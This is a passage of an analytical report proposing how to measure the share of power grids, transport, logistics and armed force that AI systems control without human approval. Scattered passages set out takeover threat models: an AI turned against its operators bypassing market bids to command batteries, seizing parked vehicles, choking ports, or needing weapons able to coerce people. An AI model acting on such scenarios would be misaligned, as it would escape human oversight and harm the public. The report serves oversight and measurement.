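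These reactions stop the fall but leave the frequency slightly low. A central computer corrects this by signalling selected power stations every few seconds to raise or lower their output, a process called automatic generation control. The stations that reacted fastest are rarely the cheapest, so the next step, economic dispatch, reallocates output by cost. In Australia's National Electricity Market, owners offer capacity in ten price bands for every five-minute interval, and the market operator accepts the cheapest offers until they cover forecast demand, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Updates to the AER’s Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026).

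Some power stations take many hours to start, so planners decide the day before which ones to run. Control-room operators supervise the whole system. They take lines out of service for repairs, order extra generation and, in an emergency, cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

| Layer | Typical timescale | What decides | Where machine learning comes in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protective relays | About 0.1 seconds | Fixed rules | Rarely |
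| Governors and battery inverters | Seconds | Fixed rules | Can choose how much battery capacity to offer |
| Automatic generation control | Every few seconds | Fixed rules | Can choose how much battery capacity to offer |
| Economic dispatch | Every five minutes | Optimisation | Forecasts demand; helps write some batteries' offers |
| Day-ahead planning | Hours to a day | Optimisation and people | Forecasts demand, wind and sunshine |
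| Control-room operators | Minutes to hours | People | Sorts alarms and recommends actions |

In optimisation, engineers specify the costs and limits, and software calculates the cheapest combination within those limits. This is far more complicated than a thermostat, but people still choose the goal and can check the answer. Optimisation alone therefore counts as automation by fixed rules rather than AI control.

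### Megawatts that AI can change

The share of the grid that is automated would be a misleading measure of AI's control. That share was already high decades ago, because relays and governors act without human approval, and it would barely change if a learning system replaced the optimisation software that handles dispatch. Counting everything that people call AI would not help much either. Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, notes that energy systems have used AI for decades, but his definition includes expert systems, which follow rules that people wrote.

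A better unit is the number of megawatts by which an AI system can change generation or consumption without a person's approval, within a stated time such as five minutes. For each power station or battery, this is

R = h − l

where h is the highest output the AI can set and l is the lowest. When a battery is charging, its output is negative. A 200 MW battery fleet that can charge as fast as it discharges therefore has a range of 200 − (−200), or 400 MW.

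Suppose a region with 1,000 MW of demand has this battery fleet, a demand forecast from a machine-learning model, and a relay that protects a 300 MW line. An operator reads the forecast and decides which power stations to start. An AI dispatches the batteries without human approval.

| Equipment | Megawatts involved | Acts without approval? | AI-controlled megawatts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand forecast | 1,000 | No | 0 |
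| Battery fleet | 200 | Yes, and AI decides | 400 |
| Relay | 300 | Yes, by a fixed rule | 0 |

AI controls 400 MW, whereas adding up all the megawatts that software is involved with would give 1,500 MW, or 150% of the region's demand. If the AI switched the fleet from full discharge to full charge, the region would suddenly be short by 400 MW, or 40% of its demand. A forecast that was 5% too low would leave it 50 MW short, and the operator would have time to notice.

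The zeros depend on how people use the equipment. If the operator accepted every forecast without review, the forecasts would in effect determine which power stations start. If an AI could change the relay's settings over a network, the line's 300 MW would count as reachable capacity.

The measure also needs a separate figure for stored energy. Batteries that hold 400 megawatt-hours (MWh) and discharge at 200 megawatts last only two hours, while a gas power station can run for as long as it has fuel. Another count should cover the breakers an AI can open or close without approval and how much power flows through each. Adding that power to the generation total would count the same electricity twice, because opening the breaker on a power station's line removes that station's output.

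### AI in the control room

Grid operators mostly describe AI as an adviser. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, published a white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), that describes systems that give staff real-time insights and recommendations. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents an alarm tool, funded by the US Department of Energy, that runs an AI model on the operator's own computers. A storm can set off many alarms, and software that picks out the important ones could save time.

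A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, studied machine learning in grid operation from 2022 to 2024. The reasons it gave for using the technology included data overload and the mental burden on operators. The consultancy Verdantix finds that adoption is growing quickly in forecasting, planning and equipment monitoring, but real-time autonomous control remains limited (*Market Insight*).

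These descriptions agree, but they come from operators, researchers and consultants who work with the industry, and they don't measure how much of the grid AI runs. No published survey seems to report how many megawatts utilities let AI change. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide from Idaho National Laboratory, cites a figure that 95% of organisations see little or no measurable return on AI. That figure covers many sectors and concerns money, so it doesn't show who controls the equipment.

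AI may not stay in an advisory role. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools to manage grid operations as well as to support operators. In October 2026 PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, held a conference on applying AI to its work, where one of its board members urged the industry to adopt "responsible optimism" (Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*).

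### Batteries in Australia

Software has taken on a much larger role at the companies that own batteries than in the control room. The best figures come from Australia's National Electricity Market, which serves the eastern and southern states. It had 261 MW of large batteries at the start of 2021 and 6.1 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, according to Enerdata's *Renewables ease pressure on Australia's wholesale market, regulator says*. Batteries set the market price 16.3% of the time in 2025, up from about 1% in 2021.

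If all these batteries could charge as fast as they discharge, switching them from full discharge to full charge would produce a swing of about 12 GW. That is almost half of average demand in early 2026, which was about 25.5 GW including demand met by rooftop solar, according to pv magazine's *Solar break quarterly generation records in Australia in Q1* (2026). However, the batteries would rarely all be discharging at full power when the switch began. DNV's simulations suggested that control of 3 GW could significantly affect the European grid, which is many times larger than Australia's.

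Owners can revise their offers until shortly before each five-minute interval. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* counts 73 million of these rebids in 2025, up from 5.4 million in 2020. Batteries accounted for 49 million of them, or about 470 every five minutes. If a person took one minute to approve each battery rebid, the industry would need more than 90 people on duty at all times.

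Owners of batteries and renewable generators use auto-bidding, in which an algorithm sets some or all of the terms of a bid with little or no human intervention. Auto-bidding now produces the "vast majority" of their rebids, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026).

The 6.1 GW is an upper limit on the large-battery capacity that learning software dispatched at the end of 2025, and the true figure could be far lower. The Australian Energy Regulator distinguishes auto-bidding that follows predefined rules from AI systems that infer what to do from their inputs. It knows of some complex AI in existing bidding software and expects much more. The number of bids is also a poor guide to megawatts, since batteries submitted 73% of the bids to supply or use energy in 2025 but produced only a small share of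 the electricity.

Tesla's bidding software, Autobidder, shows why it is hard to define which equipment AI controls. Tesla describes a numerical optimisation model that trades continuously within parameters set by a human operator. But the software also forecasts prices, demand and generation, and Tesla claims that its algorithms keep improving with experience. If a learned forecast feeds straight into the optimisation, no person reviews it before the battery acts on it. It would make sense to count such a battery as AI-controlled, even though a conventional calculation determines the final trade. A control-room forecast is different because an operator reads it before deciding what to do.

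Tesla (2026) told the regulator that it had 8 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of storage operating in Australia and at least as much again under contract or construction. If those batteries take two to four hours to discharge, 8 GWh corresponds to 2 to 4 GW. Some of them may be in homes, outside the National Electricity Market, or run by other software, so we can't assume this is Autobidder's share of the 6.1 GW.

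### Does bidding amount to control?

Bidding software has less freedom than an AI connected directly to a power station. The owner has to set ten price bands by 12:30 pm the day before trading, and after that the software can only move capacity between them. The market operator's software decides which offers to accept. Tesla says people also set the price thresholds and the limits on how full or empty a battery can be.

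Software still has considerable freedom. It can make a battery very likely to run by moving capacity into the cheapest band, and can usually keep it idle by moving capacity into the most expensive one. The Australian Energy Regulator compared seven batteries in New South Wales at times when supply was tightest. The two that were their owners' only generators offered 60% of their capacity below the market price, compared with 35% for the five that belonged to larger portfolios. The owners' incentives probably explain the difference, and nothing suggests that AI misbehaved. But the comparison shows how much bidding choices can affect electricity supply when it is most needed.

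An AI that had turned against its operators might bypass bidding if it could send commands directly to the battery. It could then ignore the market operator's instructions, and the price bands would not restrain it. A census should therefore record whether the software only submits bids or also operates the battery. Autobidder does both, since Tesla describes it as a trading and control platform.

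Common command is a concern here too. The regulator worries that if several companies use the same supplier's AI, it could treat their combined capacity as a single block, which might raise prices even if nobody intended it. Tesla replies that its software cannot coordinate with others unless people tell it to. That may well be true of the current version, but an update could change it, so regulators would need to know how many megawatts depend on each supplier.

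### Virtual power plants

A virtual power plant is a group of small devices, such as home batteries and car chargers, that software operates as if they were one power station. pv magazine puts the capacity of Australia's home batteries at 6,716 MW, but it may have meant megawatt-hours, the unit sellers normally use for home batteries. If so, and if the batteries take at least two hours to fully discharge, their power is at most about 3,400 MW. Either way, the figure is the capacity that virtual power plants could potentially use, not the capacity they already operate.

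Better figures may come from a rule change that lets groups of small devices bid into the Australian electricity market and receive dispatch instructions. It was due to take full effect in May 2027, but the market operator has proposed a pause. Even with the change, household meters would not show exactly how much power the software controls, because they record batteries together with refrigerators and other appliances that the software does not control. The Australian Energy Regulator calls the power these appliances use "passive load". Statisticians would have to subtract it to avoid overstating how much power the software controls.

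### What holds AI back and what pushes it forward

AI remains advisory in North American control rooms partly because of reliability rules. The people who make real-time decisions about the high-voltage grid must hold a certificate from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets those rules.

Utilities also need to explain what went wrong after a failure. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This matters because a single wrong recommendation can lead to a chain of failures and an outage, according to OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*.

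Rare events are another reason for caution, since a learning system may have seen few examples of them. Kroposki gives peak demand during the Texas winter storm of February 2021 as 69 GW, compared with 57 GW in a typical winter and 67 GW in an extreme one. An extreme-winter figure that people had worked out in advance would also have been too low, so the storm is not a clear argument for relying on people.

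In Australia, owners have automated their bidding even though they are responsible for every bid that breaks the rules, including bids written by another company's software. The software company may be liable as well. Tesla argues that batteries have to use algorithms to comply with the rules, because their charge can change quickly and unexpectedly. Where people can't do the work in time, legal responsibility seems to make owners supervise the software rather than do without it.

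The number of decisions is also growing. Australia's market grew from 295 registered generating units at the end of 2020 to 420 at the end of 2025, and average bids per unit rose from about 23,000 to 189,000 a year. In October 2021, the market began settling payments every five minutes, which rewards owners who react quickly. Jones and colleagues say that in the United States, ageing equipment and the spread of small energy sources require faster decisions than traditional methods were designed to provide.

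A fixed rule, rather than AI, may be the best response when demand on the grid changes within seconds, because engineers can test it in advance and it works almost instantly. NERC issued an urgent alert about such events in 2026, after large computing facilities cut their demand so quickly that operators had little or no time to respond. AI has a bigger advantage when thousands of devices need new instructions every few minutes, which is too much work for people and too varied for simple rules. Batteries and virtual power plants fit this description, so AI control of the grid will probably grow fastest there.

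### Records that could supply the figure

Australia already collects much of the necessary data. Owners must give a reason for every rebid and state when circumstances changed and when they became aware of the change. The Australian Energy Regulator accepts automatic logs as supporting records if they capture the inputs, logic and result of each decision.

In March 2026 the Australian Energy Regulator proposed adding the letters "AB" to the reason code of every rebid made by an auto-bidder. Tesla opposed this, arguing that auto-bids are already easy to recognise, that customers' audit logs show when a person intervened, and that the regulator already has more data than it can easily handle. The last objection is weak, since each record already contains a written explanation and two letters add very little to it. The logs are useful, but the companies hold them, and a tag would let the regulator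 count auto-bidder rebids without asking each company. In June the regulator delayed the revision that would introduce the tag, because of the proposed pause to the rule change on small devices.

With the tag, the regulator could estimate the megawatts under automatic bidding as

A = R₁t₁ + R₂t₂ + … + Rₙtₙ

where R is the range of each battery or power station and t is the share of five-minute intervals in which software wrote the final bid and nobody changed it. Only the final bid counts, because the market operator ignores earlier ones. A battery with a range of 200 MW and automatic bids in 90% of intervals would add 180 MW. This average is suitable for following the trend. For a worst case, the regulator should use the full 200 MW, since an AI could choose its moment.

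The tag would not distinguish systems that learn from those that follow fixed rules. The regulator could make that distinction through another of its March proposals, which would require companies to certify, test and keep records of each bidding model, and to be able to suspend it at any time. Tesla objects that certification would require modelling every possible market outcome, which it says is computationally unfeasible, and could delay bug fixes. A register could avoid both problems by recording only the model's name, its supplier, whether it learns from data and which batteries it runs. Those details would also show how much battery capacity is run by models from the same supplier.

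Other regulators have some of the relevant information. The Australian competition authority's *Inquiry into the National Electricity Market report* (2026) examines the bills of customers in virtual power plants, so the authority could also ask the companies involved how many megawatts they control. New York has audited its utilities' use of AI and warned of a "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. In future audits, the state could ask which equipment the AI can operate without approval.

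In North America, NERC's security standards require utilities to identify the computer systems that could affect the high-voltage grid and to grade them, partly by how many megawatts they could affect. Utilities could also record whether each system contains a machine-learning model and whether that model can issue commands. NERC would have to keep these records confidential but could publish a total for each region. The total would leave out most home batteries, which connect to local networks that these standards generally don't cover.

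## How much transport and logistics AI runs

A power station needs fuel and spare parts, so an AI that ran the grid would still depend on whoever delivered them. Many supplies start at a mine, pass through a port and a warehouse, and arrive by road. AI's share of the work varies widely between these stages, and people report it in different units.

### Mines and ports

In some open-pit mines, fleet software assigns each truck a place to load and a place to dump, and the truck drives itself between the two. People usually still operate the excavators and repair the trucks. According to the trade publication Mining Technology, the research firm GlobalData counted 3,832 driverless haul trucks in July 2025, up from 2,080 a year earlier. China's fleet grew from 562 to 2,090, accounting for 87% of the increase.

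GlobalData expected the number of driverless mining trucks to approach 5,000 by the end of 2030, but it seems to have passed that already, based on suppliers' figures. By 2026 EACON had delivered more than 3,000 driverless trucks and Komatsu had commissioned 1,000 very large ones, according to the mining magazine Skillings. Krishnan reports in the same magazine that a third supplier, CiDi, has its system on about 1,900 trucks. These add up to about 5,900, without counting Caterpillar, one of the largest suppliers. Some of the trucks may have broken down or not yet started work, so the number in operation could be lower.

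A count of trucks ignores their size. Komatsu's 1,000th truck can carry 290 tonnes, according to Mining Connection, but it counts the same as a truck a quarter as big. The count also doesn't show how many trucks AI controls, since a truck that follows a surveyed road and stops for any obstacle may run mostly on fixed rules.

At a container port, software plans where each container goes, and cranes and vehicles move it there. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* finds some automation at 76 of the world's roughly 850 main terminals, or 9%. It sorts them into three grades:

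- semi-automated (50 terminals): cranes stack containers in the yard by themselves;
- fully automated: the vehicles that carry containers around the terminal also drive themselves;
- completely automated: the cranes that load and unload ships are automated too, or people operate them remotely.

Automated terminals are larger than average, so they have 14.7% of the total area. The 26 terminals in the top two grades make up only 3% of terminals but have about 7% of the area, estimated from average sizes. Completely automated terminals have been the fastest-growing group since 2021, according to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Cumulative Number of Automated Terminals and Automated Surface*. China has the most automated terminals built or under construction, according to *2025 Annual Report* (2025), a review of the country's ports by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

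The top grade is an imperfect measure of AI control because it includes cranes that a person steers from an office. Like other teleoperated machines, these cranes count as reachable capacity rather than held capacity.

### Warehouses and road freight

Amazon has the largest warehouse robot fleet with a published total. When it announced in 2025 that it had a million robots, it had 1.56 million employees, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of the robots do one narrow job. Amazon describes mobile robots that carry shelves or parcels across the floor, and an arm called Robin that lifts parcels from a conveyor onto a mobile robot. Software assigns the jobs and routes. Epoch AI rates picking varied items as something robots can already do commercially, but people still handle many of the items that robots cannot.

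The robots also depend on people to keep them running. Amazon's highly automated warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, needs 30% more staff in reliability, maintenance and engineering, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. A Fortune (2024) reporter's tour of another large Amazon site started late because staff were fixing a robotic system that had failed.

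Road freight is harder to automate than mine haulage because trucks on public roads meet pedestrians, roadworks and other drivers, most of which a mine can keep away. Even if a truck drives itself, somebody has to load it, secure the load, change a burst tyre and unload it. A count of self-driving trucks would therefore be a poor measure of how much freight could move without people.

### Robotaxis

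The best data on AI in transport comes from robotaxis, because regulators require companies to report some of it. Waymo's recalls in November 2026 appear to cover its whole US fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Waymo operates in 15 cities, where it provides more than half a million paid rides and drives about 6 million driverless miles a week.

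The number of cities Waymo serves is a poor measure of the size of its robotaxi service. In early September, Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities, while Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas. Herger also relays Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each area, which range from a few dozen cars in Denver to more than 1,200 around San Francisco. San Francisco and Los Angeles together had about half the fleet.

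*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses filings with the state regulator for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo's rides in California fell by 3% from the previous quarter, to 4.08 million, while its miles rose by 18%, to 33.3 million. The cars had no rider for 47.9% of those miles. These empty miles count in full here, because AI controls an empty car just as much as an occupied one. The cars still stop for remote human assistance about four times per 100 rides.

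In China, Baidu's purpose-built Apollo Go robotaxis cost $28,000 to $30,000 each, according to Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*. Twenty thousand would cost at most $600 million. By comparison, Waymo raised $16 billion in a single funding round (Waymo, 2026). Tariffs and other restrictions keep American operators from using cheap Chinese sensors, so the Chinese fleet could grow faster for the same money.

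### What metro railways measure well

Metro railways have a better system. An international standard, IEC 62290, grades each line by who does which part of the job.

| Grade of automation | Driving and stopping | Closing the doors | Handling emergencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Driver, by sight | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver, with a system that enforces speed limits and signals | Driver | Driver |
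| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | Attendant on the train | Attendant on the train |
| 4 | System | System | System, with staff elsewhere |

The metro industry reports how many kilometres of line run at Grade 4. Anyone can check this figure, because metro lines are public and their routes rarely change, and can divide it by the length of the whole network to get the share that runs at Grade 4. The grades also distinguish routine driving from emergency handling, which fleet counts usually don't.

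Kilometres of line don't show how many people a line carries, so a quiet airport shuttle could add as much to the total as a crowded city-centre line of the same length. Grade 4 also doesn't show whether a line uses AI. Driverless metros have run since the 1980s, long before modern machine learning, mostly on fixed rules. To measure AI control, the data would need an extra column for whether a learning system makes each decision.

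For ports, the existing three grades are a good start, but the unit should be containers rather than terminals or hectares. Ports already count containers in twenty-foot equivalent units (TEU), with a standard 40-foot container counting as two. Suppose a terminal handles 2 million TEU a year. Its yard cranes stack 90% of that volume without human help, and people operate all of its ship cranes remotely. The terminal would report 1.8 million TEU stacked and none unloaded at the top grade. It should also report who clears a jammed crane.

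Tonne-kilometres, the weight of a load multiplied by the distance it travels, could be used to measure AI's share of trucking. Suppose a truck carrying 20 tonnes drives itself for 400 km on the motorway, and a person drives the remaining 30 km at the two ends. That is 8,000 tonne-kilometres at the top grade and 600 below it, so AI does 93% of the haulage. But the truck could not complete any deliveries without people. Trucking companies should therefore publish the share of journeys that need nobody on the road or at the depot, alongside the share of tonne-kilometres.

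### The choice of denominator

Waymo's share of transport depends largely on the market it is measured against. *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (The Star, 2025) reports that the analytics firm YipitData put Waymo at 27% of San Francisco's ride-hailing market in 2025. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) gives YipitData's estimate for June 2026 as 15%. The drop doesn't show that Waymo lost customers, because the area YipitData measures changed as Waymo's service area expanded. The investment firm BOND explains that the earlier figure was a share of bookings by value within a San Francisco operating zone.

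The share is much smaller when measured against a larger total. Uber and Lyft together complete about 25 to 27 million trips a month in California, according to the blogger Donnelly, who cites the state regulator. Waymo's 1.53 million rides in September 2026 were therefore between 5 and 6% of the three companies' total. Across the United States, about 285 million registered vehicles travel roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year.

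| Denominator | Waymo's share, 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Ride-hailing bookings in San Francisco, by value | 15% |
| Ride-hailing trips in California | 5–6% |
| Miles driven in the United States | About 0.01% |
| Registered vehicles in the United States | About 0.0016% |
| Freight, in tonne-kilometres | Practically zero |
| Deliveries of food, fuel and medicine | Practically zero |

Waymo had driven 270 million autonomous miles by the end of June 2026, a distance Americans collectively drive in about 45 minutes. Waymo's share of miles is about six times its share of vehicles because robotaxis are on the road for much of the day, while private cars are usually parked. The share of miles is a better guide to what AI does now, while the share of vehicles is a better guide to what AI could do in an emergency if it seized parked vehicles.

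Tonne-kilometres measure physical work and allow comparisons between very different machines. A mine truck that carries 290 tonnes for 5 km does 1,450 tonne-kilometres. A robotaxi that carries 100 kg of rider and luggage on an average Californian trip of 4.25 miles (6.8 km) does about 0.7. One load of ore therefore counts as much as about 2,000 taxi rides. That is reasonable for estimating how much material an AI could move, but by the same measure a load of gravel counts for far more than a box of insulin.

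Counting parcels avoids the problem of weight but doesn't show how much of the handling robots do. The Wall Street Journal reported that robots assist in some way with 75% of Amazon's deliveries, according to TechCrunch's *Amazon deploys its one millionth robot, releases generative AI model*. A parcel counts towards the 75% whether a robot did nearly all the handling or only carried it across the floor once. The share of handling steps that robots complete without help would be a better measure.

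For a conflict between people and AI, the most relevant measure is the share of essential supplies that depends on AI-controlled machines. A government could choose a short list of goods, such as flour, diesel, chlorine for drinking water and common medicines, then estimate how much less of each would arrive within two weeks if all those machines stopped. Waymo would score close to zero, even in San Francisco. This would take far more work than counting vehicles, because officials would have to trace each product through many companies. But the list would need only a few dozen products, and governments already do some of this tracing to prepare for other emergencies.

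### Chokepoints

Goods have to pass through every stage of a supply chain, so an average across the stages can hide the danger. Suppose AI handles 10% of a country's mining, 60% of its port traffic, none of its trucking and 30% of its warehousing. The average is 25%. If the AI systems stopped work and people could not take over, the share of imports still arriving would be

F = min(1 − a₁, 1 − a₂, …, 1 − aₙ)

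where a is AI's share of each stage the goods go through. Imports would fall by 60%, because however many trucks were waiting, the ports could pass only 40% of the usual cargo. The formula assumes that no stage has spare capacity. If the human-run ports could take half of the diverted cargo, imports would fall by only 30%, as long as the other stages could cope.

Ports are a plausible chokepoint. India Seatrade News' *Global Container Port Throughput Crosses 1 Billion TEU in 2025* (2026) reports that 171 ports handled 87% of the world's container traffic in 2025. PortNews' *19 global terminal operators lift market share to 49.9% in 2025* (2026) reports that 19 companies handled half of the world's traffic, and that the largest, PSA International, handled 69.9 million TEU, or 7%. These figures don't measure how much AI the ports use. But if one of these companies installed the same AI planning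 system in all its terminals, that system would direct more of the world's trade than all robotaxis and mine trucks combined.

Chokepoints also exist on a much smaller scale. On 4 July 2026, crowds heading for San Francisco's fireworks caused severe traffic jams. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Uber wrote to the city that Waymo's cars had obstructed key roads. Uber competes with Waymo, and far more people drove into the city than officials had expected, so the letter is weak evidence about who was to blame. The obstruction is plausible, though, because a handful of stationary cars can close a two-lane road if they stop side by side. The hundred or so Apollo Go cars that stopped in Wuhan were also a small part of that city's traffic.

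Routing software is the hardest chokepoint to count because it may not control any machines. If an AI assigns routes to 5,000 human truck drivers, it controls no vehicles by the definition used here, since the drivers could refuse. But if it sent them all to the wrong depots, shops might run out of food before anyone worked out the correct routes by hand. A census should list such systems separately, with the amount of freight that depends on each.

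For every possible chokepoint, officials could compare how many days it would take to find a way round it with how many days of stock the customers who depend on it hold. If hospitals keep ten days of a medicine and it takes two weeks to divert shipments to another port, they would go without the medicine for four days. A port that takes three days to replace would be much less worrying, even if AI ran all of it.

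### How quickly AI could take over more of it

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks that physical deployment is slow even when the technology works. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he describes visiting George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later Starship was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects that the robots needed more engineering to make them reliable and easy to repair, that people had to maintain them, and that each delivery made little profit.

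Lee's other example is Waymo. Ten years ago its software handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Now that the cars work, he expects Waymo to need years more to build enough of them and get permission to run them. This is one reason he thinks AI will depend on people for decades, while Cotra expects that dependence to end in less than ten years.

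The latest figures mostly support Lee on robotaxis. Waymo's paid rides doubled from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026 (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*), but in November the company was still saying only "over half a million". Regulation also slowed Waymo down. After 11 incidents in which its cars entered closed lanes, none of which hurt anyone, California barred it from freeways and the company suspended freeway trips nationwide. California imposed the ban even though Waymo's own analysis finds that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

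Waymo reportedly plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Its fleet grew by 16% between June and November. At that rate, it would take about four years to reach 20,000 cars. Even if Waymo's miles doubled every year, they would take a decade to go from 0.01% to 10% of all American driving.

Driverless mine trucks are the best evidence against Lee. Their number worldwide rose by 84% in a year, and China's nearly quadrupled. His explanations apply less to mines, where trucks never meet the public and a single owner can order hundreds at once. One Chinese coal mine has 420. But a private site isn't enough for automation to spread, since ports are private too and only 9% of the main terminals have any. This may be because automating a terminal often means rebuilding much of it, whereas a mine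 can convert trucks it already owns. At one Australian pit, the driverless trucks are ordinary Komatsu models fitted with EACON's equipment.

If AI control spreads mainly through converting existing machines, the number of new vehicles poorly predicts how fast it could spread. Governments should also count the existing trucks, cranes and forklifts that a kit could convert, and record how many days each conversion takes.

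## How much armed force AI can direct

An AI that ran a country's ports and trucks could stop food from arriving, but to arrest people or hold a building it would need coercive capacity, meaning weapons, police or guards that acted on its instructions. Armies keep careful records of their weapons, but mostly by type, which doesn't show which parts of an attack a machine carries out by itself.

### Five steps in an attack

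In an armed attack, a person or machine has to find a possible target, identify it, decide to attack it, steer a weapon to it and strike. Machines can take over any of these steps without the others.

| Weapon or software | Find | Identify | Decide | Navigate | Strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone that a pilot steers by video | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| The same drone with AI guidance in the final approach | Person | Person | Person | Person, then AI | AI |
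| Long-range drone with fixed coordinates | Person | Person | Person | Fixed rules | Fixed rules |
| Drone that homes in on radar signals | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Fixed rules |
| Ship's automatic anti-missile gun | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | None needed | Fixed rules |
| Drone that searches for vehicles with a trained model | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
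| Target recommendation software | AI | AI | Person | Not involved | Not involved |

Weapons that complete an attack by themselves are much older than modern AI. In a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke trace them back to the torpedoes that homed in on sound in the Second World War. Dozens of countries have warships with automatic guns for shooting down missiles. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) date Israel's Harpy, a drone that attacks radars, to the late 1980s. These weapons follow fixed rules. A simple rule can find a radar because radars transmit signals, whereas finding a parked truck usually takes a person or a trained model.

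AI guidance in the final approach leaves the decision to attack with a person, but it still changes who is in control. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the link to the operator the one critical weakness that today's drones share, because jamming, hills or distance can cut it. A drone that can finish its attack without the link avoids this weakness, but an operator who changed their mind would still need the link to call it off.

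### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The US Defense Department first defined autonomous weapons in a 2012 directive, as weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted at the time by the Federation of American Scientists). The wording has barely changed since. The definition applies whether the software learns or follows fixed rules.

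The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander could plausibly meet the standard by choosing the area, time and kind of target, then launching a weapon that selects the individual target. If the weapon can't finish within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request more instructions.

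The directive requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these approvals. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones, if they attack equipment rather than people. The directive doesn't cover mines at all. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "semi-autonomous" with what academics call a human in the loop, and "operator-supervised" with a human on the loop, where a person watches and can step in.

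The definition may soon change more often. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would limit the risks of a revision that sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced human judgement. A new definition could create a false trend, as the Census Bureau's new question did when it raised the bureau's measure of AI use. The department could avoid this by publishing counts under both definitions for a year.

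The Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a bill that would put the standard of "appropriate levels" of human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't explain what this judgment would look like. Without an explanation, nobody can count the weapons that meet the standard.

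The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to limit what autonomous weapons may attack, however well people supervise them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger. It would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus that had carried soldiers would not qualify, because it might be full of civilians again by the time the weapon struck. The American directive allows autonomous weapons that attack people if senior officials approve them.

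This distinction is useful for measurement whether or not governments adopt the ban. A weapon that recognises only radars can destroy air defences, but it can't guard a prison or clear a street. A census should therefore have a separate category for autonomous weapons that can attack people, since an AI would need those to make individuals obey.

The UN's expert group on these weapons uses a third wording. Its December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), describes a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The chair had restored "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The word could matter because a weapon that chooses among targets a person has already identified may count under the American wording but not under the UN's. The draft still counts weapons whose operators set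 the target's parameters in advance.

### One arsenal, five totals

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think the American definition is a poor guide to the risks of AI, and cite critics who say it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. They propose a two-part test. First, the system must need machine learning to function, and that machine learning must bring its own risks, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places. Second, the system must contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice.

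Suppose a country has the following arsenal:

- 50,000 mines;
- 20,000 drones that pilots steer all the way;
- 5,000 drones in which a trained model steers the final approach after a person has chosen the target;
- 200 radar-hunting drones that follow fixed rules;
- 100 automatic guns on crewed ships, with operators watching;
- 300 drones that use a trained model to search for vehicles and choose which to attack;
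- one program that recommends targets to officers.

| Definition | Weapons counted |
| --- | --- |
| Everything that selects and engages targets by itself | 50,600 |
| US directive, which leaves out mines | 600 |
| US directive, only weapons that need senior review | 500 |
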